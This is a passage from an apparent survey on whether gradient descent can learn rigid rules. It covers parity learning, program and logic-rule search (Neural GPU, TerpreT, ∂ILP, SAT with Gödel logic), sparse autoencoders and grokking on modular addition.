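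In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks can use this larger signal. They trained many kinds of network on parities of k = 2 to 4 bits hidden among n = 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in almost every combination of network, starting weights and loss. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. No statistical query learner can avoid this kind of growth, so gradient descent came close to the best such learners can do.

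The loss usually stayed flat for most of the run and then dropped suddenly, but several findings count against the idea that the network found the answer by chance. A random search over sets of bits would be most likely to succeed on its first try, but none of a million runs finished near the start. Repeated runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when they used different examples. Making the network wider eventually stopped reducing the time, although extra width should help a random search by allowing more guesses at once.

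The gradient can show which bits are relevant before the network's answers improve. In one example, a single ReLU unit has five inputs and all its weights are 1. The target is the parity of the first two bits, and the loss is minus the correlation between the unit's output and the target. The slopes below are averaged over all 32 inputs.

| Weight | Slope of the loss | Direction of the gradient step |
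|---|---|---|
| First or second bit (relevant) | −0.1875 | up |
| Third, fourth or fifth bit (irrelevant) | +0.0625 | down |

A single ReLU unit can't compute this parity, but its first gradient step already separates the relevant bits from the others, because the gradients for the two groups of bits differ in size. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. In the case they analysed, the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so about n^(k−1) examples are enough to detect it.

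A second calculation shows why the loss can stay flat while the weights improve. Barak and colleagues studied an idealised network that divides the input into k groups, each containing one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, the weight w on each relevant bit grows at the rate w², because its slope is the product of the other two relevant weights. After training time t, w = 1/(1 − t). The weight reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at 0.75 and 100 at 0.99.

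If each group has 10,000 bits, the irrelevant bits together contribute random variation of about 100, the square root of their number. The relevant weight matches this only after 99% of the time it takes to grow without limit. It grows throughout, but for most of the run it is too small to affect the error. Barak and colleagues found a similar hidden signal in ordinary networks. The largest change to any weight since the start of training rose steadily while the loss stayed flat. Researchers have also reported hidden progress before networks suddenly generalise in modular addition.

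The 2022 results have limits. The number of steps grew faster on larger problems than on small ones, and the main proof for ordinary networks requires an even k, special starting weights of +1 and −1, and batches of about n^k examples. Later theory has addressed some of these limits. *Learning High-Degree Parities* cites a 2024 proof that two-layer networks can learn parities of a fixed number k of bits from about n^(k−1) examples, which matches the statistical query limit. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) proves a similar match for targets that depend on a single weighted sum of a few of the inputs.

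Even when gradient descent matches the limit, learning longer parities still takes a lot of computation. There are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 bits out of 50, and each extra bit in the parity multiplies the computation by roughly n, the number of input bits.

### Imitating any learner

The statistical query limit applies to averages, but stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of one computes each gradient from a single example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that such bounds do not automatically cover every form of stochastic gradient descent.

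*Poly-time universality* proves that if an efficient algorithm can learn a family of targets from examples, stochastic gradient descent on a suitably built network can learn it too, with almost the same accuracy. For parity, the network can carry out Gaussian elimination.

The proof treats the network as a computer. Some of its weights serve as memory, and other parts of the network carry out the steps of a chosen learning algorithm. The starting weights contain the complete algorithm but no information about the target. The designer arranges the connections so that each gradient step changes the intended memory weights without changing the parts that run the algorithm. A correctly predicted example would produce no gradient, so the network would not learn from it. To prevent this, the general construction adds random bits to the input.

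The construction also needs enough weights to change at each step, and for parity it updates a number proportional to n. The paper proves that learning fails within polynomially many steps if the number of weights updated per step grows more slowly than n/log n and each weight is stored with limited precision. Learning also fails if the starting weights and gradients contain enough random noise. Ordinary random starting weights don't contain the construction, so the theorem doesn't imply that a standard network will learn a long parity.

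Abbe, Kamath and colleagues extended the result to larger batches. If the batch size, b, multiplied by the precision of the gradient, ρ, is below 1/8, stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network can again imitate any learner that uses examples. With a batch of 1,000 and slopes limited to between −1 and 1, ρ has to be smaller than 1/8,000.

The average of a yes-or-no quantity over b examples is always a multiple of 1/b, so a precise enough reading can be rounded to the exact multiple. This gives the number of examples in the batch that have a given property. By asking about narrower and narrower properties, the learner can isolate one example and read all its bits. If the precision ρ is too coarse for the batch size, so that bρ² is large compared with the logarithm of the problem size, the learner can do no more than statistical queries allow. Abbe and colleagues note that engineers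 often train deep networks with only a few bits of precision.

A general proof that gradient descent cannot learn parity is therefore impossible, so any proof that it fails has to restrict the network, the starting weights, the noise or the precision. The ordinary cases matter most for the objection, and the negative results for them are much stronger.

### Rules with useful parts

In *The staircase property* (2021), Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues studied targets that contain a parity of many bits and the shorter parities that lead up to it. An example is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each bit is +1 or −1. The three terms are uncorrelated, and each adds 1 to the mean squared error until the network learns it.

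| Terms learned so far | Error on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | Error on x₁x₂x₃ alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| x₁ | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

The staircase target contains the same three-bit parity, but each step towards it lowers the loss. Once a network has found x₁, it can combine it with one new bit to find x₁x₂, then combine that with another to find x₁x₂x₃. For a staircase of 10 terms over 50 bits, a learner that tests one new bit at a time needs at most 50 + 49 + … + 41 = 455 tests. Finding the 10-bit parity without the shorter terms means searching about 10 billion sets of 10 bits.

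Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved that networks can learn staircase functions in polynomial time using a variant of gradient descent that trains layer by layer and changes one weight at a time. In experiments, ResNets, a standard type of deep network, also learned such functions with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Furman and colleagues describe later work on leap complexity, which is roughly the largest number of new bits the learner must combine at once. A staircase that adds one bit at a time has the smallest possible leap, while a parity on its own has a leap equal to its number of bits.

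Training data can also help by supplying intermediate results. In another experiment in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, networks saw several images, each containing a line, and had to give the parity of the lines' slopes. Networks trained only on the final answer learned more slowly as the number of images grew, until they made no visible progress. Networks that also trained on the slope in each image did much better, even though they trained for 2,500 steps instead of 20,000. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), revealing one bit of a three-bit parity reduces the problem to a two-bit parity. Language models can also learn parity when their training includes intermediate steps.

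### Which rigid rules are out of reach

Every target in the table below is a parity on evenly distributed inputs, so all of them are equally rigid. But the computation needed to learn them ranges from polynomial to exponential.

| Target | Training | Cost of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown parity of any subset of n bits | Noisy gradients averaged over all inputs, any network and starting weights | Exponential in n |
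| Unknown parity of any subset of n bits | Single examples, purpose-built network | Polynomial in n |
| Unknown parity of k bits, with k fixed | Ordinary two-layer network | About n^(k−1) examples |
| Parity of all n bits | Two-layer network, Gaussian starting weights | Exponential in n |
| Parity of all n bits | Two-layer network, starting weights of ±1 | Polynomial in n |

The objection is right about long parities under ordinary conditions. When the inputs are evenly distributed, the labels give only the final answer, and the network starts from ordinary Gaussian weights, these theorems and experiments give no reason to expect gradient descent to succeed. But the proofs assume more than that a rule's variants fail. The variance bound requires a very large number of uncorrelated candidates, and the proofs for a single known parity require a particular kind of starting point.

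Rigidity also depends on the data. Suppose each bit is +1 three quarters of the time instead of half. For the target x₁x₂x₃, always answering +1 is then right 56% of the time, copying x₁ 63%, and using x₁x₂ 75%. The rule is the same, but incomplete versions of it now help predict the target. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs are uneven in suitable ways. This advantage shrinks as parities get longer. For a parity of 20 bits with the same bias, the correlation between a single bit and the target is only about two in a million.

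The number of candidates also matters for logical rules. If a rule of inference is one of 100 uncorrelated alternatives, the variance bound allows a signal of up to a tenth of G, which is no obstacle to learning. A task that chains ten such choices has 10²⁰ combinations. If those were also uncorrelated and training scored only the final answer, the signal would be at most 10⁻¹⁰ of G. So a single step of reasoning can be easy to learn even when a long hidden chain of such steps is infeasible. Barak and colleagues left open how often real tasks, such as processing language or writing programs, contain hidden searches of this kind.

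## 2014 to 2026: searching for programs and logical rules by gradient descent

From 2014, several research groups tested the objection directly by using gradient descent to search for programs or logical rules. They defined a space of candidates and made the choice among them continuous. This worked on small problems, although methods designed for discrete search often did better.

### The price of a smooth path

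Suppose there are N candidate rules for answering a yes-or-no question. One is always right, and each of the others is right half the time. Rule i gets an adjustable number zᵢ, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_N))

To answer a question, pick a rule at random according to the weights. If rule 1 is the right one, the accuracy is

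p₁ + ½(1 − p₁) = ½(1 + p₁)

Accuracy therefore rises smoothly from 50% to 100% as p₁ goes from 0 to 1, even though no wrong rule is better than a guess. The slope of accuracy with respect to z₁ is ½p₁(1 − p₁). If all weights start equal, p₁ is 1/N and the slope is about 1/(2N). For 100 rules that is 0.005, and for 10 billion it is 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

The slope always points toward the right rule, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a wrong one. But with N rules and a step size of η, it needs roughly 2N/η steps before the right rule has half the weight. With 100 rules and η = 0.1, that is about 2,100 steps, each involving all 100 rules. Testing the rules one at a time would find the right one in a single pass.

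A program usually involves too many choices to list every candidate. Ten choices with ten options each give 10 billion programs. Researchers can instead use a separate softmax for each choice, which needs only 100 adjustable numbers. But if every program except the right one scores 50%, the slope for each correct option is still about 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹, as the variance bound on gradients suggests. So even though the search is continuous, the slope may shrink in proportion to the number of candidates. Separate softmaxes make the search easier only when a partly right program scores better than a wrong one.

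### Networks that learn to add and multiply

Alex Graves and colleagues introduced the Neural Turing Machine in 2014. An ordinary program chooses one memory cell to read at a time. The Neural Turing Machine relaxes this discrete choice by reading a weighted mixture of all the cells, so gradient descent can adjust the weights. Kaiser and Sutskever describe two drawbacks in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). Every step has to access the entire memory, and a long sequence of steps amounts to a very deep network, which is hard to train.

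Kaiser and Sutskever proposed the Neural GPU, which does more of its work in parallel. It writes the whole input into a grid of numbers, then repeatedly applies the same local update everywhere in the grid. Longer inputs get a larger grid and more updates, but the weights stay the same. Kaiser and Sutskever trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and compared it with two recurrent networks, one with an added memory called a stack. The table shows how often every bit of the answer was right.

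| Task | Neural GPU | Recurrent network with a stack | Standard recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 20-bit numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding 100-bit numbers | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Adding 2,000-bit numbers | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplying 2,000-bit numbers | 100% | not tested | 0% |

These results come from searches over 729 training runs, which differed in their settings and random starting points. Usually only a few of the resulting Neural GPUs worked at 2,000 bits, although many more worked at 200. Adding random noise to the gradients helped, as did dropout, which sets a random fraction of the network's values to zero during training. For multiplication, relaxing the requirement that every update use the same weights was also crucial. Training began with several separate sets of weights, often six, and gradually pulled them together into one.

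Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found that even the successful networks had not learned the exact rule. These networks added more than 99% of random long numbers correctly but failed when a carry had to travel a long way, as in 99999999 + 1. The researchers trained 1,121 networks on decimal addition from different random seeds. In 94% of them, the error rate passed 50% once a carry had to cross between 7 and 9 digits, while the best network reached 112 digits. They estimated, by rough extrapolation from the successful runs, that it would take 200 million attempts to find a network that could carry across 1,000 digits.

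The networks failed here for almost the opposite reason to the one in the objection. A carry passes through a position only if the two digits there sum to 9, which happens one time in ten. A network that loses its carry after eight digits is therefore wrong on fewer than one in a million random sums of 100-digit numbers. Gradient descent finds this variant of addition easily because it is almost perfect, but learning the exact rule would then barely reduce the loss. Training on 20-digit sums with long carries helped, but the networks usually learned to carry across only 20 digits, not 30.

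Multiplication had similar gaps. One network that did well on random 100-digit numbers multiplied 2 by 2 correctly but gave the wrong answer when 99 zeros preceded each 2.

Better design made the results depend much less on luck. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, reported that all their trained models had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. Their version learned binary multiplication in 800 steps, compared with 30,000 for the original Neural GPU. But a model with an error rate below 1% can still fail on rare inputs, such as those that require long carries.

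### Gradient descent against constraint solvers

The Neural GPU's program is hidden in its weights. In *TerpreT*, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) used gradient descent to search for programs that a person could read, and compared it with other methods on the same problems. TerpreT is a language for describing a type of program, such as a logic circuit, along with examples of what the program should do. The gradient method gives each unknown part of the program a softmax over its options and runs all the options in proportion to their probabilities.

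One of its competitors was Sketch, a system that fills in the missing parts of a program by solving logical constraints. The table shows six of the 12 tasks. For gradient descent, it gives the share of random starts that reached a correct program, both for the best training settings and averaged over all the settings tried.

| Task | Gradient descent, best settings | Gradient descent, all settings | Sketch |
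|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine that inverts bits | 100% | 51% | solved in 3 seconds |
| Turing machine that subtracts one | 25% | 2% | solved in 3 seconds |
| Circuit that adds three bits (a full adder) | 0% | 0% | solved in 4 seconds |
| "Access", a program with branches | 50% | 1.1% | solved in 4 seconds |
| "Decrement", a program with branches | 5% | 0.04% | solved in 9 minutes |
| "List-K", a program with branches | 0% | 0% | solved in 92 minutes |

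Sketch solved all 12 tasks. Gradient descent solved six, even though Gaunt and colleagues tuned it for each task and ran it from many random starts, but gave the solvers one attempt and no tuning. Training five times longer on the full adder produced 3 successes in 2,400 runs.

The Parity Chain is a problem designed to find out why gradient descent fails. It has K unknown bits arranged in a ring. The first bit is 0, and each pair of neighbours must have an even sum, so every bit must be 0. A person can solve it by going round the ring one bit at a time.

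In the relaxed version, each bit i has a probability μᵢ of being 1. If its left neighbour has settled on 0 and its right neighbour on 1, the bit matches the left one with probability 1 − μᵢ and the right one with probability μᵢ. Gradient descent increases log(1 − μᵢ) + log μᵢ, which is highest at μᵢ = ½, so μᵢ stops there. A row of wrong 1s can therefore remain with a ½ at each end, as in 0, ½, 1, 1, 1, ½, 0, because the slope is zero for every bit.

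Gaunt and colleagues proved that a ring of K bits has at least 2^((K−1)/2) of these traps, or about 10¹⁹ for 128 bits. Plain gradient descent solved every ring of 4 bits, 53% of rings of 8 bits, 14% of rings of 16 bits, and none of 32 bits or more. With added noise and careful tuning, it solved 80% of rings of 64 bits, but no settings worked for 128 bits.

The cause is different from the one in the parity proofs, where a learner that sees only the parity of many bits gets almost no signal about which bits matter. In the Parity Chain, every constraint involves just two neighbouring bits and gives a clear signal, but the signals from the two sides cancel out.

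Spare parts help gradient descent, much as Rumelhart and colleagues had suggested in 1986. A NAND gate, a simple circuit, needed two gates and two wires in this set-up, and gradient descent found it from 36% of random starts. With one extra gate and one extra wire, it succeeded from 60%. Spare gates also made the full adder easier to find. Constraint solvers, however, usually slow down when given extra parts, because the search space is larger.

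### Learning if-then rules

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, applied the softmax method to logical rules. Their system, ∂ILP, receives some background facts and examples of a relation, and looks for if-then rules that define the relation. In one task, the facts say which number is 0 and which number follows which, and the examples say which of the numbers from 0 to 10 are even. ∂ILP found these rules:

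- X is even if X is 0.
- X is even if some even number Y is related to X by a helper relation.
- The helper relation holds between Y and X if X comes two places after Y.

The system had to invent the helper relation, and the second rule refers back to the relation it defines. The rules hold for numbers of any size.

∂ILP starts from a template that sets how many clauses (if-then rules) and helper relations to use, and lists every clause that fits. Two clauses define each relation, and a softmax assigns a weight to every possible pair. The system applies all the pairs to the facts in proportion to their weights, repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, and compares its conclusions with the examples. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. When the examples contained no errors and training did not get stuck, the weights settled entirely on definite rules.

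∂ILP's success depended on the task. It succeeded from every random start when learning which points in a network of arrows lie on a loop, but from only 30% of starts when learning "divisible by 5", even with helper relations carried over from an earlier task. A failed run usually matters little, because its training loss shows that it failed. If 30% of runs succeed, the chance that 20 runs all fail is less than one in a thousand.

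Memory was a more serious limit. If each of two clauses has 1,000 candidates, there are a million pairs, and ∂ILP needs a weight for each. Evans and Grefenstette tried using a separate set of weights for each clause, which would need only 2,000 weights, but this was much less effective. They therefore tested ∂ILP only on tasks with small training sets, and on relations between at most two things.

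The rules generalised well largely because ∂ILP restricts the form they can take. Its clauses contain only variables, never particular numbers, so it can't memorise that 4 is even. Like Marcus's network with shared weights, ∂ILP generalises because an engineer has excluded solutions that don't generalise.

But gradient descent also gave ∂ILP abilities that older rule-learning systems lacked. A single wrong label can prevent those systems from finding the intended rule, whereas ∂ILP still performed reasonably well with up to 20% of the labels wrong. It can also learn from the output of an image-recognition network. In *Learning explanatory rules from noisy data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2018), it learned "less than" from pictures of digits. After seeing only 40% of the possible pairs, it had a low error rate on new ones, and a standard network did much worse.

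### How soft logic loses its gradient

To run rules on values between true and false, a system needs a continuous version of AND. There are several, which all agree when every input is exactly 0 or 1 but have very different slopes. The table shows three of them for the inputs x = 0.3 and y = 0.6.

| Version of AND | Formula | Value | Slope for x | Slope for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller of x and y | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
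| Łukasiewicz | x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | x times y | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The Łukasiewicz version has zero slope until x + y exceeds 1. The product version gives both inputs a slope, and it worked best in ∂ILP, but its slopes shrink quickly in long formulas. If 20 inputs all have the value 0.5, the slope for each is 0.5¹⁹, or about two in a million. The Gödel version keeps a slope of 1 however long the formula is, but only for one input.

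In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) call the vanishing gradient, a slope too small to train on, a "notorious" problem that still affects networks built from AND and OR units. An earlier system countered it by changing the definitions of AND and OR and using a special training method. Perreault and colleagues added a step that resets rules during training, and their network recovered the winning lines of tic-tac-toe from finished boards.

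### Gradient steps as discrete search

Daniele and van Krieken showed in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search* (2025, revised 2026) that gradient descent with the Gödel version of AND behaves like a well-known kind of discrete search. It does so because this version of AND uses only one of its inputs, a property that can make it seem a poor choice for gradient descent.

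They studied Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is a set of alternatives joined by OR, such as "A or not B". Each variable gets a real number, positive for true and negative for false. NOT reverses the sign, AND takes the smallest of its inputs, and OR takes the largest. Gradient steps then adjust the variables' numbers to raise the value of the whole formula.

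1. The signs always agree with ordinary logic. The smallest of several numbers is positive only if all of them are, and the largest is positive if at least one is. Rounding the variables to true or false therefore never changes whether the formula counts as true.
2. AND and OR each pass the slope to a single input. Following the slope down from the whole formula leads to exactly one variable, and the step changes only that one.
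3. If the formula is false, the clause with the smallest value is also false. The step therefore changes a variable in an unsatisfied clause.
4. Within that clause, OR picks the alternative closest to being true. The step moves its variable towards zero, and after enough steps the variable crosses zero and flips.
5. Once the formula is true, further steps push the chosen variable away from zero, so nothing flips.

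This is a local search that repeatedly finds an unsatisfied clause and flips one of its variables. Some SAT solvers do the same but choose the variable differently. So gradient descent can make discrete changes to a logical assignment as long as the formula shows which clause is unsatisfied, even if an almost correct assignment doesn't get a nearly perfect score.

Local search can also repeat the same steps forever without finding a solution. For example, the formula "(A or B) and not B" is true only when A is true and B is false. Suppose A starts at −1, B starts at 0.15, and each step is 0.2. The clause "not B" is false, so the search lowers B to −0.05. Now "A or B" is false, and the search raises B back to 0.15 because B is closer to zero than A. This cycle repeats, so the search never changes A, which must become true to satisfy the formula.

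Daniele and van Krieken break such cycles by adding a random number to each variable before calculating the step. Suppose A = −1 and B = −0.05, and the noise changes them to −0.5 and −0.75. A is now closer to zero, so the step raises A instead of B. Enough of these steps can make A true.

Because random noise sometimes changes a variable's sign, the variable's number also determines the probability that the variable is true. Daniele and van Krieken proved that the noisy formula is true exactly as often as it would be if each variable were drawn independently with that probability. The search therefore adjusts a probability distribution over assignments rather than a single assignment.

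They tested the method on SATLIB, a standard collection of SAT problems, using only problems that have a solution. The table gives the average share of problems that at least one of 100 runs solved.

| Problems | Product logic | Gödel logic | Gödel logic with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (UF) | 6.6% | 11.5% | 99.4% |
| Planning | 0% | 0% | 28.6% |
| Verification (BMC) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

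On the random problems, noise raised the success rate of individual runs from 0.9% to 74.5%. This is strong evidence that plain Gödel logic fails on them because it gets trapped, not because its slopes are uninformative. But noise was not enough for the planning problems, and it made no difference on the verification problems.

### Learning the rules as well

In these SAT tests, the formula was given and the search only had to find values that satisfy it. Other systems learn the formula too. SATNet, introduced in 2019, places a smoothed solver inside a neural network, so training can adjust the clauses and the image recognition together. Its best-known test was Sudoku with pictures of digits. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) recounts that a 2020 study exposed limitations when SATNet had to work out without labels which symbol each picture stood for, and that a 2021 study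 partly overcame them. Success at visual Sudoku therefore does not by itself show that a system can learn the symbols and the rules together.

Daniele and van Krieken's Sudoku test avoided part of this difficulty by supplying the rules. Their network learned to judge whether a grid of 81 handwritten digits was valid, using only labels for whole grids. It was right 63% of the time, about as often as an existing method, and took less than half as long to train. Most of the errors may come from misreading digits, since a network that reads each digit correctly 99.4% of the time reads all 81 correctly only about 61% of the time. They also began training with each Sudoku constraint separately, which gave a stronger signal than the label for the whole grid.

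Bizzaro and Daniele extended Gödel logic so it could be used to learn rules. Their language lets an engineer leave parts of a formula open. For example, "[a, b] and [c, d]" stands for four formulas, each using one option from each pair of brackets. Every option has a weight, and the system shifts the weights so that exactly one in each pair of brackets is above one half. Rounding the weights therefore gives a definite rule at any point in training, and on every input the rule's answer matches the continuous model's rounded answer. With product logic, rounding the weights can change the answers.

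### Where solvers still win

In their SAT tests, Daniele and van Krieken compared their method only with other forms of soft logic, not with SAT solvers. They acknowledge that their method can still get stuck and that it lacks the global deduction of modern SAT solvers. In the formula that trapped plain gradient descent, "not B" forces B to be false, and "A or B" then forces A to be true, so deduction solves the problem in two steps without any search. The Parity Chain is just as easy, since each bit determines the next. Deduction can also prove that a formula has no solution, whereas a local search that fails might have missed one.

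Work from 2026, such as *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere*, suggests dividing the task between the two approaches and using gradient descent only to fit a program's numerical constants. Constants are the part of the problem where a value close to the correct one is still partly right.

So the evidence favours solvers for finding a small program from a few clean examples. Gaunt and colleagues accepted this in 2016, but thought gradient descent had more promise when there were large amounts of data and descriptions in ordinary language as well as examples. They argued that searching through discrete options would then matter less and recognising patterns would matter more.

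## 2021 to 2026: feature directions and exact algorithms in small networks

According to the objection, gradient descent can find a feature direction but not an exact algorithm. Researchers have tested both claims on networks small enough to analyze in detail. Training found feature directions easily, though they were hard to verify. Contrary to the objection, it also sometimes found an exact algorithm.

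### Finding a direction from labelled examples

The simplest tool for finding a direction is a linear probe. A researcher records a network's activations h on many inputs and labels each input with a property y, such as 1 if the text is in French and 0 if it isn't. The probe is a direction w and an offset b that minimise

average of (w·h + b − y)²

This loss is a quadratic function of w and b, so its surface is shaped like a bowl. Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches the bottom from any starting point. Getting close is enough, since a slightly wrong direction still keeps most of the signal.

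A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that probes can read many properties even from networks with random weights. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers must change the activations and observe the output. In one experiment the survey describes, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) switched off a neuron that detects French text. The loss rose by 8% in a language model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

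### More features than dimensions

A layer of 100 neurons has room for only 100 perpendicular directions, but a network may have to keep track of many more properties. It can do so by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied this in 2022 with small networks known as toy models of superposition. Such a network squeezes a list of feature values x through a narrower hidden layer and then tries to restore them:

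x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) includes an example in which five features share two dimensions. Training can arrange their directions as a regular pentagon, 72° apart. The table shows what happens when the directions have length 1, the offset b is −0.31 for every feature, and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1.

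| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading along its direction | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After the offset and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features 2 and 5 have positive readings even though they are inactive, because their directions overlap with that of feature 1. The offset removes this interference but also shrinks the reading for feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both active, each reading falls to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The offset then makes both readings negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. The arrangement therefore works only when features are seldom active together. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 2% of them.

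The ReLU is essential. In the survey's simplest case, two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained.

This is a soft target in the objection's sense. Turning one of the five directions by 1° changes each reading by less than 0.02, so a slightly wrong arrangement works almost as well as the right one.

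### Finding directions without labels

Nobody has a full list of the features in a language model, so researchers also look for directions without labels. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of parts:

z = ReLU(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Each column of D is a candidate feature direction, and the matching number zᵢ, called a latent, gives its strength on the current input. An autoencoder has many more latents than the layer has neurons. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most latents at zero. λ sets the balance between them.

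Gradient descent can lower this loss even at a very large scale. Shi and colleagues report that researchers have trained autoencoders with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the 34 million were ever active. The results can also be useful. Marks and colleagues (2025) found that about 100 latents accounted for most of a small language model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the model broke down when they removed the part of the activations that the autoencoders had failed to rebuild.

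A low loss does not guarantee that the directions are the network's own features. Suppose one latent should have the value a but has the value z, and the others are zero. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the latent is too small. Later designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest latents instead of penalising their size.

Sparsity can also make a latent misleading. Suppose one latent represents words that start with S and another represents the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but the loss is lower if the second latent's direction also includes the "starts with S" direction and the first latent stays at zero. The first latent then looks like it detects words that start with S but misses some of them, which researchers call absorption. A design that makes nested parts of the autoencoder work on their own cut one measure of absorption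 from 0.49 to 0.05 in Google's Gemma 2 2B model.

The reconstruction term also favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not those directions affect the output. In a case study by Braun and colleagues (2024), an ordinary autoencoder had 593 latents near one such direction, although removing that direction after the first word or word fragment barely changed the model's output. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had only two latents there.

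*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how much the scores of these methods depend on learning by comparing fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some weights stayed frozen at random values. On one common test, which predicts properties from five latents at a time, the frozen versions scored only 3–8% lower. A version whose directions could move only slightly from their random starting points matched, and sometimes beat, full training on measures of reconstruction.

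So even for feature directions, a falling loss is weak evidence that gradient descent has found the right ones. This problem differs from the one in the objection, because gradient descent has a slope to follow, but the slope may lead to directions that the network does not use.

### An algorithm for addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 past a full turn, so the answer is 37.

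Addition modulo 113 is as rigid a rule as parity, which for two bits is addition modulo 2. If we change the rule slightly, by adding the first number to twice the second, the answer is right only when the second number is 0. That happens for one pair in 113, the same success rate as random guessing.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer with one layer on this task. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It eventually answered almost all the others correctly as well. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how it did so. The network turns addition into rotation:

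1. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which mark a point on a circle. The frequency w is 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. The network mainly uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the points for a and b with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result marks the point for a + b. A full turn makes no difference to a point on a circle, so this step also takes care of the modulus.
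3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up these values over the five frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1, but an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6.

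This gap lets a network with imprecise weights follow an exact rule, because each wave can be slightly wrong without changing which answer scores highest. It also makes partial versions of the network's algorithm useful, even though the addition rule itself has no useful near misses. Even one weak wave makes the right answer more likely than average, and strengthening it helps further.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five cut the loss on unseen pairs by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. The account is still an approximation, since a weighted sum of the five waves explains only 95% of the variation in the output, and only 433 of the network's 512 hidden units closely follow a single frequency.

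### Slow progress behind a sudden jump

The network learned the training pairs quickly but did badly on unseen pairs for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). Its accuracy on the unseen pairs then jumped to nearly 100%, an effect researchers call grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they used two measures to look for them in earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

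| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network therefore built the general algorithm during thousands of epochs in which its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delayed benefit to noise from the memorised solution, which drowned out the general one. Accuracy jumped when training removed that noise. The hidden progress that Barak and colleagues found on parity followed a similar pattern.

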